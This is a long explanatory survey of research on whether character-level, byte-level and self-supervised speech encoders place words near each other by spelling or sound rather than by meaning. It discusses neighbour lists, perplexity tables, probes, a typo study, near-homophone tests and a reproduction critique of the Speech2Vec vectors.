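| Word | Lookup vectors | Characters, before highway layers | Characters, after highway layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | conservatives, we, guys, i | your, young, four, youth | we, your, doug, i |
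| while | although, letting, though, minute | chile, whole, meanwhile, white | meanwhile, whole, though, nevertheless |
| his | your, her, my, their | this, hhs, is, has | hhs, this, their, your |
| richard | jonathan, robert, neil, nancy | hard, rich, richer, richter | eduard, gerard, edward, carl |

Before the highway layers, almost every neighbour is spelled like the original word. Afterwards, "you" is closest to "we", though they share no letters, and "while" has moved near "though". But spelling still has a strong influence. The closest word to "his" is now "hhs", probably the abbreviation for the US health department. The neighbours of "richard" are now first names, but three of the four also end in "ard". Kim and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain mistakes like "hhs". They printed neighbours for only eight words, so the lists illustrate the change but don't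 measure its size.

The highway layers also improved the model's predictions. Perplexity was 84.6 without them, 79.7 with one and 78.9 with two. It rose to 92.6 with an ordinary layer in their place, which has to recompute every entry instead of carrying some over, although the researchers note that this layer may have been hard to train. The lookup model scored 85.4, so the character model was slightly better even without highway layers. The rest of the network, a two-layer LSTM that processes the words in order, could evidently make good use of vectors straight from the filters.

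Kim and colleagues expected each filter to detect a stem or an affix, but most of the strings the filters picked out were neither. *From Characters to Words to in Between* (2017) tested character models on languages with different kinds of morphology. The character models learned how similarly spelled words are related, but models given a correct analysis of stems and affixes made better predictions. So character encoders miss some of the meaning even in morphology, where spelling is a good guide to it.

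### When the vectors have to score words

A language model uses word vectors to represent the words it has seen and to score candidates for the next word. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) tested vectors built from characters for both purposes. The training text had about 0.8 billion words and a vocabulary of 793,471. With a vocabulary that large, a lookup table at the output alone needs about 820 million weights.

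To score a candidate word w, the model takes the dot product of a vector h, which represents the context so far, and the word's output vector e_w:

z_w = h · e_w

It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the character version, a network like the one Kim and colleagues built computes e_w from the letters of w.

| Input vectors | Output vectors | Perplexity | Weights (billions) |
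|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Lookup | 30.6 | 1.8 |
| Characters | Lookup | 30.0 | 1.04 |
| Characters | Characters | 39.8 | 0.29 |
| Characters | Characters with a correction per word | 35.8 | 0.39 |

Character-built input vectors did no harm, and the model that used them was the best single model in the study. Character-built output vectors made the predictions much worse. Jozefowicz and colleagues explain that the map from spelling to vector is smooth, meaning that a small change in the letters produces a small change in the vector. This ties together the scores of similarly spelled words. For "dog" and "dig", the ratio of the two probabilities is

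p(dog) / p(dig) = exp(h · (e_dog − e_dig))

and the dot product can be no larger than the length of h times the distance between the two word vectors. Suppose that h has length 20 and the vectors are 0.1 apart. The dot product is then at most 2, so the model can never consider "dog" more than about 7.4 times as likely as "dig", whatever the context. After "she took her puppy and her old", it ought to prefer "dog" by thousands to one.

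The model cannot easily overcome this limit by moving the two vectors apart, because the same filters build both. An update that raises the score of "dog" in some context will usually raise the score of "dig" too. Jozefowicz and colleagues had to train the character output layer with a much smaller learning rate, and the layer still could not properly separate words that are spelled alike but have very different meanings.

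Their remedy was to add a small correction that the model learns separately for each word:

z_w = h · CNN(letters of w) + h · M corr_w

CNN is the character network, corr_w is a list of 128 numbers specific to word w, and M is a matrix that expands this list to the length of h. The difference between the scores of "dog" and "dig" now includes the term h · M(corr_dog − corr_dig), which doesn't depend on spelling. The correction added about 100 million weights and closed 4.0 points of the 9.8-point gap between the character output layer and the best model.

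Two other differences between the models probably contributed to the gap. The researchers first trained the LSTM with an ordinary lookup table at the output, then froze it and trained only the new output layer, so the context vectors h remained suited to lookup vectors. The character version also had far fewer weights, so some of the correction's benefit may come from size alone.

Even so, the contrast between input and output makes sense. At the input, the LSTM can magnify the small difference between the vectors for "dog" and "dig" before the model makes a prediction. At the output, the dot product is the last step, so two vectors that are close together get nearly the same score. Vectors that group words by spelling are therefore most likely to cause trouble when a system compares them directly.

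This also helps to explain why Cao and Rei's character encoder did badly on capitals and currencies. They trained the vector for "dog" to have a high dot product with the vectors of the words around it, again with no layers in between. The correction term gave each word a few weights of its own and reduced the problem, which suggests that shared weights were at least partly responsible.

### Tests on pairs of words

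Lists of neighbours depend on which words the researchers choose to print, and later studies measured whole sets of word pairs instead. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (Lee, Guo and Qiu, 2022) introduced Byte2Word, a model in which a single attention layer combines the bytes of each word into one vector and 24 further layers then process the words of the sentence together. The researchers noticed that the first-layer vectors for "live" and "liver" were suspiciously close, so they correlated the similarity of these vectors with several measures of string similarity.

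The correlation was 0.49 for edit distance, 0.74 for Jaro similarity and 0.87 for Jaro-Winkler similarity. Jaro similarity depends on how many letters two words share in roughly the same places. Jaro-Winkler adds a bonus if the words begin with the same letters, which raises the score for "live" and "liver" from 0.93 to 0.96. Since the bonus is the only difference between the two measures, the beginnings of words seem to affect these vectors especially strongly.

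However, the pairs came from a database of inflected forms, such as "walk" and "walking". Such pairs are often similar in both spelling and meaning, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two the encoder responds to. It may also overstate the importance of beginnings, because inflected forms in many languages differ mostly at the end. Lee and colleagues suspect that their narrow first layer can hold only shallow information about letters and that the layers above add the rest. The complete model does handle meaning, since its average score on a standard set of language-understanding tasks was within half a point of a comparable subword model's.

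Edman, Toral and van Noord (2022), in *Subword-Delimited Downsampling for Better Character-Level Translation*, separated spelling from meaning by comparing four kinds of word pairs. Their encoder applies filters to the letters, as Kim and colleagues' does, and keeps the highest values within each subword. They took the resulting vectors, before any attention layer, from models trained to classify text. The table shows the average cosine similarity of each kind of pair, in standard deviations above or below the encoder's overall average. "Seen" means that both words occurred in the training text, and "unseen" means that neither did.

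| Kind of pair | Example | Characters, seen | Characters, unseen | Lookup, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of the same word | take, takes | 5.75 | 6.06 | 1.03 |
| One letter apart | pour, tour | 4.68 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Spelled very differently | bulb, faster | −0.52 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synonyms spelled very differently | camp, tent | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.18 |

The character encoder's cosine similarities had an overall average of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Seen pairs like "pour" and "tour" therefore had a similarity of about 0.73, while synonyms like "camp" and "tent" had about 0.27. The synonyms were no closer together than unrelated words with equally different spellings. This is very nearly the ordering by form shown earlier with the invented vectors for "dog", "dig" and "puppy".

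Training on particular words may have taught the encoder something besides their spelling, such as that "take" and "takes" belong together more than "pour" and "tour" do. Forms of the same word scored 1.07 higher than pairs one letter apart when both words were in the training text, but only 0.44 higher when neither was. This evidence is weak because it includes only 92 unseen pairs of forms of the same word, and these may differ from the seen pairs in other ways.

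The lookup vectors didn't group "pour" with "tour", but they hardly grouped synonyms either, with a score of 0.18 against 0.05 for unrelated words. The training task apparently did little to bring synonyms together, so the character encoder's input can't fully explain its failure with synonyms, though it can explain why the encoder grouped lookalikes so strongly.

Balazs and Matsuo (2019), in *Gating Mechanisms for Combining Character and Word-level Word Representations*, compared vectors with human ratings of word pairs instead. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested the word vectors on ten sets of rated pairs. On WordSim353, the set that Cao and Rei used, the correlation with the ratings was −0.02 or −0.05 for vectors built only from characters, depending on the training data, and 0.39 or 0.61 for lookup vectors.

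The comparison favors the lookup vectors, because they began as GloVe vectors already trained on a great deal of text, while the character encoder started from scratch. Cao and Rei's character encoder reached 0.345 on the same pairs after learning to predict surrounding words. The difference between 0.345 and zero suggests that the training task matters a lot. Learning to judge whether sentences contradict each other apparently does little to make a character encoder group synonyms.

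Balazs and Matsuo also let the model mix the two kinds of vector, using a gate much like the one in a highway layer:

v = g ⊙ v_char + (1 − g) ⊙ v_word

The mixture raised the better of the two lookup correlations from 0.61 to 0.69, so the character vectors contained useful information even though the distances between them did not correlate with the ratings. The model also learned to rely more on characters for rare words, whose lookup vectors are poor because training seldom updates them.

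However, an encoder that starts from spelling can evidently group at least some words by meaning. *Transferable Neural Projection Representations* (2019) describes a model that computes a word's vector from its spelling and learns by predicting the surrounding words. The neighbours listed for "city" are "town", "village", "borough", "township" and "county". Even the misspelling "wwoamn" has "man", "herself" and "men" among its neighbours.

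These were selected examples, though, and excluding rare words from the list of candidates can completely change the results, as it did for Cao and Rei's encoder. An encoder can learn how people use a common word from its many occurrences, but it has little information about a rare word beyond its letters.

### Inside a byte language model

Edman and colleagues suggest that later layers may still distinguish synonyms from unrelated words, even though the first vectors do not. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what later layers do in a much larger model. This model has a billion weights and 28 layers, and was trained to predict the next byte of text. It has no built-in division into words, but its input includes learned vectors for short strings of bytes as well as for single bytes.

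The researchers had the model copy a string of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions in the original string, mostly near the ends of words or parts of words. The model kept attending to the same position while producing several letters in a row. The vector at the end of a chunk seems to come to represent the whole chunk, much as a token would.

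Wang and colleagues tested whether these summaries are good enough for the rest of the computation, which attention patterns alone can't show. Without retraining the model, they divided the text into spans of about four bytes, replaced the vectors within each span by their average for a range of layers, and then returned to one vector per byte. Performance suffered badly when the range began early in the network, but recovered when it began at about layer 17. With averaging in layers 21 to 27, the model did nearly as well as normal, so a quarter of the network could work without a separate vector for each byte.

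The same treatment badly damaged a subword model in almost every range of layers. But the treatment is probably harsher on a subword model, because a subword token already covers about four bytes, so averaging several tokens would blend whole words together.

Subword models have a smaller version of this task because they must assemble long words from two or more tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined twelve of them and found that they do this in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last token of the word, and the next part of the layer combines that signal with the last token's own vector. The byte model needed separate letters until about 60% of the way through its layers. The two experiments measured different things, but a byte model plausibly needs more of its depth to get from letters to words.

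Wang and colleagues also measured how hard each byte was to predict. The model's error was at most 0.1 bits for 56.6% of bytes, compared with 16.3% in the subword model. Once a word has begun, its remaining letters are often easy to predict from its spelling. The error was above 4 bits for 7.43% of bytes, mostly near the start of a chunk, where the model has to choose what to write next.

This affects whether such a model has any reason to learn meaning. The easy 56.6% of predictions contribute at most 0.06 bits per byte to the average error, while the hard 7.43% contribute at least 0.30. Although most predictions may need little beyond spelling, most of the error comes from those that need more. Gradient starvation should also have a limited effect here, because the bytes that are easy to predict from spelling are different examples from those that are hard to predict from it.

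The byte model still retains information about spelling. On tasks that require manipulating the letters of words, it scored 99.6%, while a subword model of the same size scored 76.4%. The model has to output letters, so its last layers need to represent them. The experiments examine where the model gathers information and don't compare synonyms with lookalikes. A vector that summarises the letters d, o and g could be close to the vector for "dig" or the vector for "puppy", and the results would fit either case.

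### Models that never see letters

Subword models also pick up spelling, as the probes for single letters showed. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) set a harder test by having a probe spell out a whole token from its lookup vector alone. They trained the probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of them perfectly from RoBERTa-Large's vectors, 32.9% from GPT2-Medium's, 40.9% from an Arabic model's, and none from random vectors.

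Some of this success comes from training on words related to the test words. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When the researchers removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours and other forms of the same word from the training set, the scores fell to between 16.5% and 19.5%. The fall also indicates that a token's nearest neighbours often share letters with it, even in a model that has never had access to letters. In English, many of those neighbours will be forms of the same word, which are also close in meaning.

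Under a strict test, a probe was only slightly better at spelling words from vectors built from characters. Itzhak and Levy tested CharacterBERT, which computes word vectors with character filters, on whole words. The probe spelled 12.9% of them correctly, compared with 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base. Without the strict test's filter, RoBERTa-Base was ahead, by 43.0% to 28.2%.

Lookup vectors pick up spelling from the order of a word's pieces, as well as from the link between a word's spelling and its use. Sato and Sasano cut the words of their training text into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Their probe for single letters was right 50.1% of the time for pieces at the beginning of a word, no better than chance, and 80.3% of the time for later pieces. English spelling restricts which letters can follow which, so each piece provides some information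 about the letters in the next. A model that predicts the next token has to learn these restrictions, and so it also learns information about letters.

Inconsistent tokenization may be another reason models learn spelling. A GPT tokenizer treats "dictionary" as one token after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and a misspelling is split differently again. A model benefits from treating all of these alike, and knowledge of spelling is a general way to do so. *What do tokens know about their characters* tested this idea by training simple word vectors on text in which some words were split at random. The probe's score rose from 63.2 with the standard splits to 66.0 when 5% of words were split randomly. At 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because the model then saw each token too rarely.

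Deeper layers also contain information about spelling. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a small subword model distinguished real words, plausible invented words and impossible strings with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may reflect how common the tokens are, since unusual strings split into rare tokens.

Subword models seem to learn about as much spelling as ordinary language modelling requires. Itzhak and Levy trained lookup vectors to encode spelling, then used them to start a new model. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, the model's error was within 0.01 of the error of a model that had started from random vectors. Developers still try to add spelling information. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), for example, keeps the usual tokenizer but computes each token's input vector from its bytes.

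### What a typo does to a vector

Changing one letter of a word affects the two kinds of encoder in opposite ways. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one random letter in each of 68,725 words from Wikipedia text. They ran the original and altered words through several subword models, including BERT and GPT-2, and compared each pair's last-layer vectors. Because raw cosine similarity is misleading in such models, they also ranked the entries of each vector and correlated the ranks.

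The correlation averaged only about 0.5 for words that were originally a single token, but was close to 1 for words that the tokenizer had already split into many pieces. If the vectors mainly represented meaning, the correlation should have been high for both, because the model could have inferred the intended word from the 100 words of surrounding text. The correlation was lower for single-token words because a typo often changes the tokens completely. BERT's tokenizer splits "contenders" into "contender" and "s", but "contelders" into "con", "tel" and "ders". When a word has many tokens, most of them may stay the same.

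Matthews and colleagues conclude that 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity" is lost when one letter changes. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation covers everything in the vector, including which tokens the model received. Some of the random changes will also have produced a different real word, in which case the vector should change. But the result shows that two vectors can be far apart even when a human reader would give the words the same meaning in that sentence.

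Subword models depend on form through the exact tokens they receive, and similar spellings can produce unrelated tokens. An encoder that grouped words by spelling would instead put "contelders" right next to "contenders". Even the deeper layers of subword models retain the identity of the word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) examined the nearest neighbours of words in context and found that in early and middle layers almost all were other occurrences of the same word. In the last layers, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets of words.

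A character encoder has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It handles typos well because small changes in spelling barely change the vector it produces for a word. When Lee and colleagues deleted 10% of the letters from the sentences in a reasoning test, in both the training and the test data, Byte2Word's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 77.2% and BERT's from 86.4% to 73.8%. When they repeated letters at random, Byte2Word lost only 0.3 points and BERT lost 7.6. But the encoder's first layer cannot distinguish typos from real differences between words. It places "liver" close to "live" for the same reason it places "contelders" close to "contenders", and only the later layers can use the rest of the sentence to separate them.

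## Do speech encoders group words by sound?

Speech encoders place words that sound alike much closer together than synonyms. Synonyms are slightly closer together than unrelated words, but it is hard to tell how much of that comes from meaning. Most of the evidence concerns self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio without transcripts, such as the widely used wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

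### How wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT work

Both models take in a waveform. Seven convolutional layers slide filters along it, as Kim and colleagues' model does along the letters of a word, and produce one vector, or frame, for every 20 milliseconds. Half a second of someone saying "dog" becomes 25 frames. Transformer layers then use attention to combine information from the whole recording, so a frame in the middle of "dog" can reflect the sounds and words around it. The Base versions have 12 transformer layers and were trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, while the Large versions have 24 and were trained on 60,000 hours.

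wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both learn by filling in hidden stretches of audio from what comes before and after. They differ in what they predict, as Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* For each hidden frame, wav2vec 2.0 picks the correct output of the convolutional layers from several candidates, using a contrastive loss. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar frames the hidden frame belongs to.

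Each hidden stretch of speech in HuBERT lasts at least 200 milliseconds. A phoneme, which is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, lasts about 65 milliseconds on average, so the shortest stretches cover only around three phonemes (Huo and Dunbar, 2026, *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*). Suppose the hidden stretch is the word "dog" in "the dog barked". Knowing what barks would help the model fill the gap, but so would much simpler knowledge, such as which sounds tend to follow which in English and how a missing sound affects the edges of its neighbours. If availability matters here as it does for images, the model should rely heavily on these simpler patterns.

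### Near-homophones against synonyms

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". The words came from LibriSpeech, a large collection of recorded audiobooks. The researchers took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning. To find near-homophones, they looked up each word's phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary and computed the edit distance between them, adjusted for length. Pairs with a distance of 0.4 or less counted as near-homophones, a threshold that only about 0.1% of random pairs meet. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one phoneme out of four, a distance of 0.25, while "bread" and "braids" have a distance of exactly 0.4.

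For comparison, they also measured random pairs, pairs of recordings of the same word, and pairs of different words spoken by the same person. They ran each experiment five times with 10,000 recorded words. The six models were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, plus WavLM-Large and XLS-R. WavLM resembles HuBERT but was also trained on artificially noisy and overlapping speech, and XLS-R was trained on speech in many languages.

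There are two ways to get a word's vector from a recorded sentence. One is to cut the word out of the audio and run the model on that piece alone. The other is to run the model on the whole sentence and keep only the word's frames. In both cases, the researchers averaged the word's frames for their main comparisons.

When Choi and colleagues ran HuBERT-Large on whole sentences, all the kinds of word pairs had almost the same cosine similarity. They suspect that attention mixes the context of the sentence into every frame, which makes all the vectors more alike. Near-homophones were still more similar than synonyms wherever the difference was clear. For the rest of the study, they cut out each word's audio before encoding it, because this separated the kinds of pairs much better and limited the comparison to the word itself. They also subtracted the average similarity of random pairs from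 every score.

In every layer of all six models, near-homophones were closer together than synonyms. Synonyms were closer than random pairs, but by a much smaller margin. The similarity between near-homophones and the similarity between synonyms tended to rise and fall together from layer to layer, so no network switched from grouping words by sound to grouping them by meaning. In HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large, similar-sounding words stayed close together up to the last layer, while in wav2vec 2.0-Large the effect was strongest in the middle layers.

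The comparison is slightly biased against synonyms. Choi and colleagues counted any two words that share a WordNet set as synonyms. "Study" belongs to 16 sets, one of which also contains "learn", "read" and "take". But "study" and "take" mean the same only in phrases like "take history", so even a perfect encoder of meaning might not put them close together. The rule for near-homophones would also include "walk" and "walks", which are close in meaning as well as sound.

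On the other hand, the small advantage of synonyms over random pairs may come partly from sound. Dautriche and colleagues found that words with similar meanings are slightly more alike in form than chance would predict, and some synonyms, such as "toward" and "towards", are nearly identical. A fairer baseline would be random pairs that sound as similar as the synonyms do. When Edman and colleagues compared synonyms with random pairs of similar spelling, the synonyms had almost no advantage left in their character encoder.

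It would also help to test a text model on the same pairs, which Choi and colleagues did not do. Edman and colleagues' lookup vectors hardly grouped synonyms either, so a low score for synonyms may not be specific to speech.

### Other languages and single voices

Choi and colleagues repeated the test across languages, using short recordings of single words in English, Chinese, Italian, Spanish, Indonesian, Polish and Swedish. Each near-homophone or synonym pair contained one English word and one word from another language, so the synonyms were translations of each other. Near-homophones were again much closer together than synonyms in both XLS-R and WavLM-Large.

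The translations were still noticeably closer than random pairs, even in WavLM-Large, which was trained only on English. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models may have a limited ability to translate. Shared vocabulary seems a more likely explanation, at least for WavLM-Large, because its training gave it no way to learn what Polish words mean. "Music" is *musica* in Italian, *música* in Spanish and *musik* in Swedish and Indonesian, so an encoder could match many translations by sound.

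Differences between voices could also have distorted the English results, since similarity between two speakers might hide similarity between two words. The researchers checked this by analysing the five speakers with the most recordings separately. The results were nearly identical, with more variation for synonyms and random pairs. The preference for sound also extends beyond self-supervised models. In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found it in four speech codecs, which compress audio into tokens.

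### Why high scores on spoken commands do not show meaning

Speech models do very well on some tasks that appear to require meaning. One is intent classification, in which a model has to work out what a speaker wants. The best-known test, Fluent Speech Commands, has about 30,000 recordings and 31 intents, which specify details such as an action ("change language") or a location ("bathroom"). Earlier work reached over 99% accuracy by training a simple classifier on the output of a frozen speech model.

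Choi and colleagues compared the speech models with a classifier that has no information about what words mean. They turned the transcript of each command into a bag of words, a list of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. With the vocabulary "blue", "sea", "is" and "red", the sentence "blue sea is blue" becomes (2, 1, 1, 0). Here, "blue" is no more like "red" than it is like "is". They trained a decision tree on these lists, which classifies a command through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it contains the word "bathroom".

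The tree got 100% of the test commands right, both on the original split into training and test data and on a stricter split in which no speaker appeared in both parts. The researchers also tried a split with as little overlap in phrases as possible, and a second dataset of 1,660 commands for smart lights. The tree almost always matched or beat the speech models.

The tree can do this because the training labels link words to intents. Once it has learned that commands containing "bathroom" go with one location, it only has to detect that word. A speech model can do the same if its vectors distinguish the sound of "bathroom" from the sounds of the other words in the commands. It doesn't need to represent what a bathroom is or that "washroom" means the same thing.

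A better test would use words missing from the training commands. If the commands included "light" but never "lamp", an encoder that captures meaning would help a classifier interpret "lamp", while one that captures sound would place "lamp" near "lamb" and "damp".

The bag-of-words result shows that a score of 99% on these commands is no evidence that a model captures meaning, because a method with no knowledge of meaning can score higher. It doesn't prove that speech models solve the task by sound, since the tree had perfect transcripts, while the speech models had to deal with different voices and pronunciations.

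### Homophones and the Speech2Vec vectors

In 2018, Chung and Glass, in *Speech2Vec*, reported an encoder that seemed to arrange spoken words by meaning. It was an audio version of Word2Vec, a standard method for learning lookup vectors by predicting the words that occur nearby. The encoder turns the audio of one word into a vector. A decoder then uses this vector to produce the audio of the three words before and the three words after it. Training minimises the squared error

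L = Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the sequence of spectral features for a neighbouring word and yᵢ is the decoder's version of it. Each recording of a word gets its own vector, and the average of these is the word's final vector.

Chung and Glass reported that these vectors did better than Word2Vec vectors trained on the transcripts on 8 of 13 sets of human similarity ratings. They suggested that speech has useful information that text lacks, such as rhythm and intonation.

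The trouble with this result is that the encoder gets one word at a time, without context. "Ate" and "eight" are homophones, so if people pronounce them in exactly the same range of ways, the encoder gets the same range of inputs for both. Their average vectors then have to be equal. If f is the encoder, x is a recording and E stands for the average over recordings,

v(ate) = E[f(x) | ate] = E[f(x) | eight] = v(eight)

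This holds for every possible f, so no amount of training can separate the two words. With a limited number of recordings the averages will differ slightly, but only by chance. Word2Vec avoids the problem because it gives "ate" and "eight" separate rows in a table.

Chen (2022), in *Homophone Reveals the Truth*, used this argument to check the Speech2Vec vectors that Chung and Glass had released. He measured the average cosine similarity of 307 homophone pairs and 307 random pairs. He also completed the partial code they had provided and trained the model himself for 500 passes through the data. The table shows the results for vectors of 50 numbers. The last two columns give correlations with human ratings on two sets of word pairs, and Chung and Glass reported the figures in the first row.

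| Vectors | Homophone pairs | Random pairs | Ratings: MEN | Ratings: WS-353-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Vec as published | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chen's reproduction | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

In the released vectors, homophones were less alike than random words. The nearest neighbours of "hail" were "thunder", "blast" and "thunders", and its homophone "hale" ranked 15,253rd. In Chen's reproduction, the nearest neighbours were "hell", "handle" and "held", and "hale" ranked ninth. The reproduction groups words by sound, as the argument predicts, and captures little of their meaning.

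Chen suspects that the released vectors came from a model trained on text. His second piece of evidence is the vocabulary. Chung and Glass said they used about 500 hours of LibriSpeech, but 1,685 of the 37,622 released words never occur in that part of the collection. The released vocabulary exactly matches the set of words that occur at least five times in the transcripts of the whole collection. Chen adds that software for locating words in audio usually fails on a few sentences. In his own attempt it failed on 127, which removed 17 words from the list, so a perfect match is more likely if someone worked directly from the transcripts.

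This evidence makes it very unlikely that the released vectors came from the method and data described in the paper. It can't show how the discrepancy arose, and there could be an innocent explanation, such as a mix-up of files. Chen raised the possibility of fabrication in a 2022 paper, but the later conference version, *A Reality Check and A Practical Baseline for Semantic Speech Embedding* (Chen and Cao, 2023), says only that a text-based model may have "wrongly produced" the results. Chung and Glass do not appear to have published a reply. A January 2025 copy of the page that accompanies the vectors, *Speech2Vec Pre-Trained Vectors* by the user iamyuanchung, still describes them as the product of 500 hours of speech and doesn't mention the criticism.

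Others have also failed to reproduce the original results. Chen describes two earlier attempts, one of which reached a correlation of only 0.08 on a related set of ratings. Sayeed and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Spoken Word2Vec*, retrained the model and got vectors that reflected sound. They suspect the decoder's task causes this, because the decoder has to produce the sounds of the neighbouring words in detail, whereas Word2Vec only has to identify those words.

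Homophones don't sound exactly alike, although the homophone argument assumes they do. In *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,000 recordings of 35 English homophone pairs, such as "wait" and "weight", from American television news. The two words in a pair differed systematically in fine details of pronunciation, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. A vector from the language model GPT-2, representing the word's meaning in context, helped predict these details. Some of that link may come from the words just before the homophone, which the vector also reflected and which can affect how people pronounce it.

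An encoder could therefore separate "wait" from "weight" slightly. But these differences are much too small to explain the released Speech2Vec vectors, in which homophones were further apart than words that sound nothing alike.

### What distances can hide

Lampinen and colleagues' experiment showed that an encoder can contain information that has little effect on the distances between its vectors. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their word-pair test. Huo and Dunbar go further, arguing that even when a vector represents information accurately in a few of its dimensions, irrelevant dimensions can obscure it.

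The results also depend on how researchers combine a word's frames. Choi and colleagues found that averaging all the frames preserved more of the similarity between synonyms, while taking only the middle frame preserved more of the similarity between recordings of the same word. Pasad and colleagues tested whether models could tell if two recordings contained the same word. When they averaged the frames and used cosine distance, some models did far better than others. When they trained a small network on the full sequence of frames, the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM scored 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 out of 1, so all three models contained information that the averages had hidden.

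Huo and Dunbar tried to remove the influence of sound directly. They labelled every frame with the phoneme it belonged to and fitted a regression that predicted the frame's vector from this label. The prediction is roughly the average vector of all frames with that phoneme. They then subtracted it:

r = h − m(p)

where h is the frame's vector, p is its phoneme and m(p) is the prediction. For a frame in the vowel of "dog", this removes whatever it has in common with the same vowel in other words. They then trained a linear probe to identify the word from the remainder r, choosing among 8,217 words.

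Before the subtraction, the probe identified the word from a single frame with just over 90% accuracy in the best layers, which were 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. Removing the phoneme barely changed accuracy. The researchers then removed triphones, which are a phoneme together with its two neighbours. Accuracy fell substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but in the best layers it stayed well above the 50.3% expected from guessing the most common word for each triphone.

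The subtraction did not remove all information about the phoneme. In the middle layers, a linear probe could still identify the phoneme from the remainder about 28% of the time, compared with about 85% before the subtraction and 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. Even so, a single frame evidently contains a good deal of information about which word it belongs to, beyond the sounds right next to it.

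That information may have nothing to do with meaning. A frame early in "elephant" could identify the word because attention has added information about later sounds. Huo and Dunbar say their experiment doesn't show how much the models encode about what words mean or how they function in a sentence. A vector that encoded only an arbitrary number for each word would pass the same test.

They did find that removing phonemes can make distances between vectors more useful. They cut recordings into likely words, clustered the pieces by their vectors, and used normalised edit distance to measure how similar the pieces in each cluster sounded. With settings from earlier work, subtracting the phoneme averages first lowered the average edit distance from 0.508 to 0.463, so the clusters became more consistent. The vectors had therefore contained some information about whole words that was hard to detect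 from the distances between them. Removing triphones made the clusters worse, so the clustering still depended partly on sound.

Another objection to the word-pair test is that it uses words cut out of their sentences. The models learned from continuous speech and rely on attention to combine information over time, but half a second of audio contains very little information to combine. A recording of "bat" alone also doesn't show whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Testing isolated words may therefore underestimate what the models learn about meaning, though HuBERT-Large also rated near-homophones as more similar than synonyms when it had whole sentences.

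### What the layers contain

Probing studies examine what each layer represents, usually with the sentence intact. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) showed that even the sound information in HuBERT is more abstract than a record of the audio. The "p" in "speak" lacks the puff of air in "peak" and sounds much like the "b" in "beak", but English speakers treat it as a "p". A probe on HuBERT's vectors grouped it with the "p" in "peak" almost perfectly. Probes on a network with random weights did worse, though still better than chance.

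The models have to learn some of these categories. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at different points in pre-training. Probes could detect pitch, stress and phoneme boundaries from the earliest points tested, but the models learned phoneme identity gradually.

Pasad and colleagues looked for word meaning in ten speech models, some of which were also trained on images or video. They compared vectors from a layer of each model with vectors that described each word's pronunciation, grammatical behaviour or meaning. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. The meaning vectors had 41 entries for broad categories. For example, "family" had a value of 0.96 in the entry for nouns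 that refer to groups.

Correlation with pronunciation peaked in lower layers than correlation with grammar or meaning. In the Base models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers. The earlier peak for pronunciation suggests that the models process sound before more abstract properties, an order that the distances in Choi and colleagues' study didn't show.

Huo and Dunbar question what such correlations prove. If a vector represents the sound of "family" precisely enough to identify the word, an analysis tool can associate the vector with any property of that word, including its meaning. Pasad and colleagues' method allows only weighted sums, which limits such associations but doesn't rule them out.

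Their test on whole sentences is harder to dismiss, because it involved no trained probe. It used 638 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning, each read aloud by four speakers. The researchers averaged the frames of each sentence and computed the cosine similarity between the averages in each pair. Counting the words that two transcripts shared gave a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings. The best layers of the speech models beat this by at least half, scoring 0.6 or more. The highest score among the speech models, 0.64, came from one that had also learned to match speech with images. A text model scored 0.77.

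Speech models thus capture more about sentence meaning than a count of shared words does, but part of this advantage could still come from sound. A word count treats "dog" and "dogs" as different words, while a sound-based encoder gives them similar vectors. Averaging frames also gives more weight to long words, which tend to matter more to a sentence's meaning than short ones like "the" and "of".

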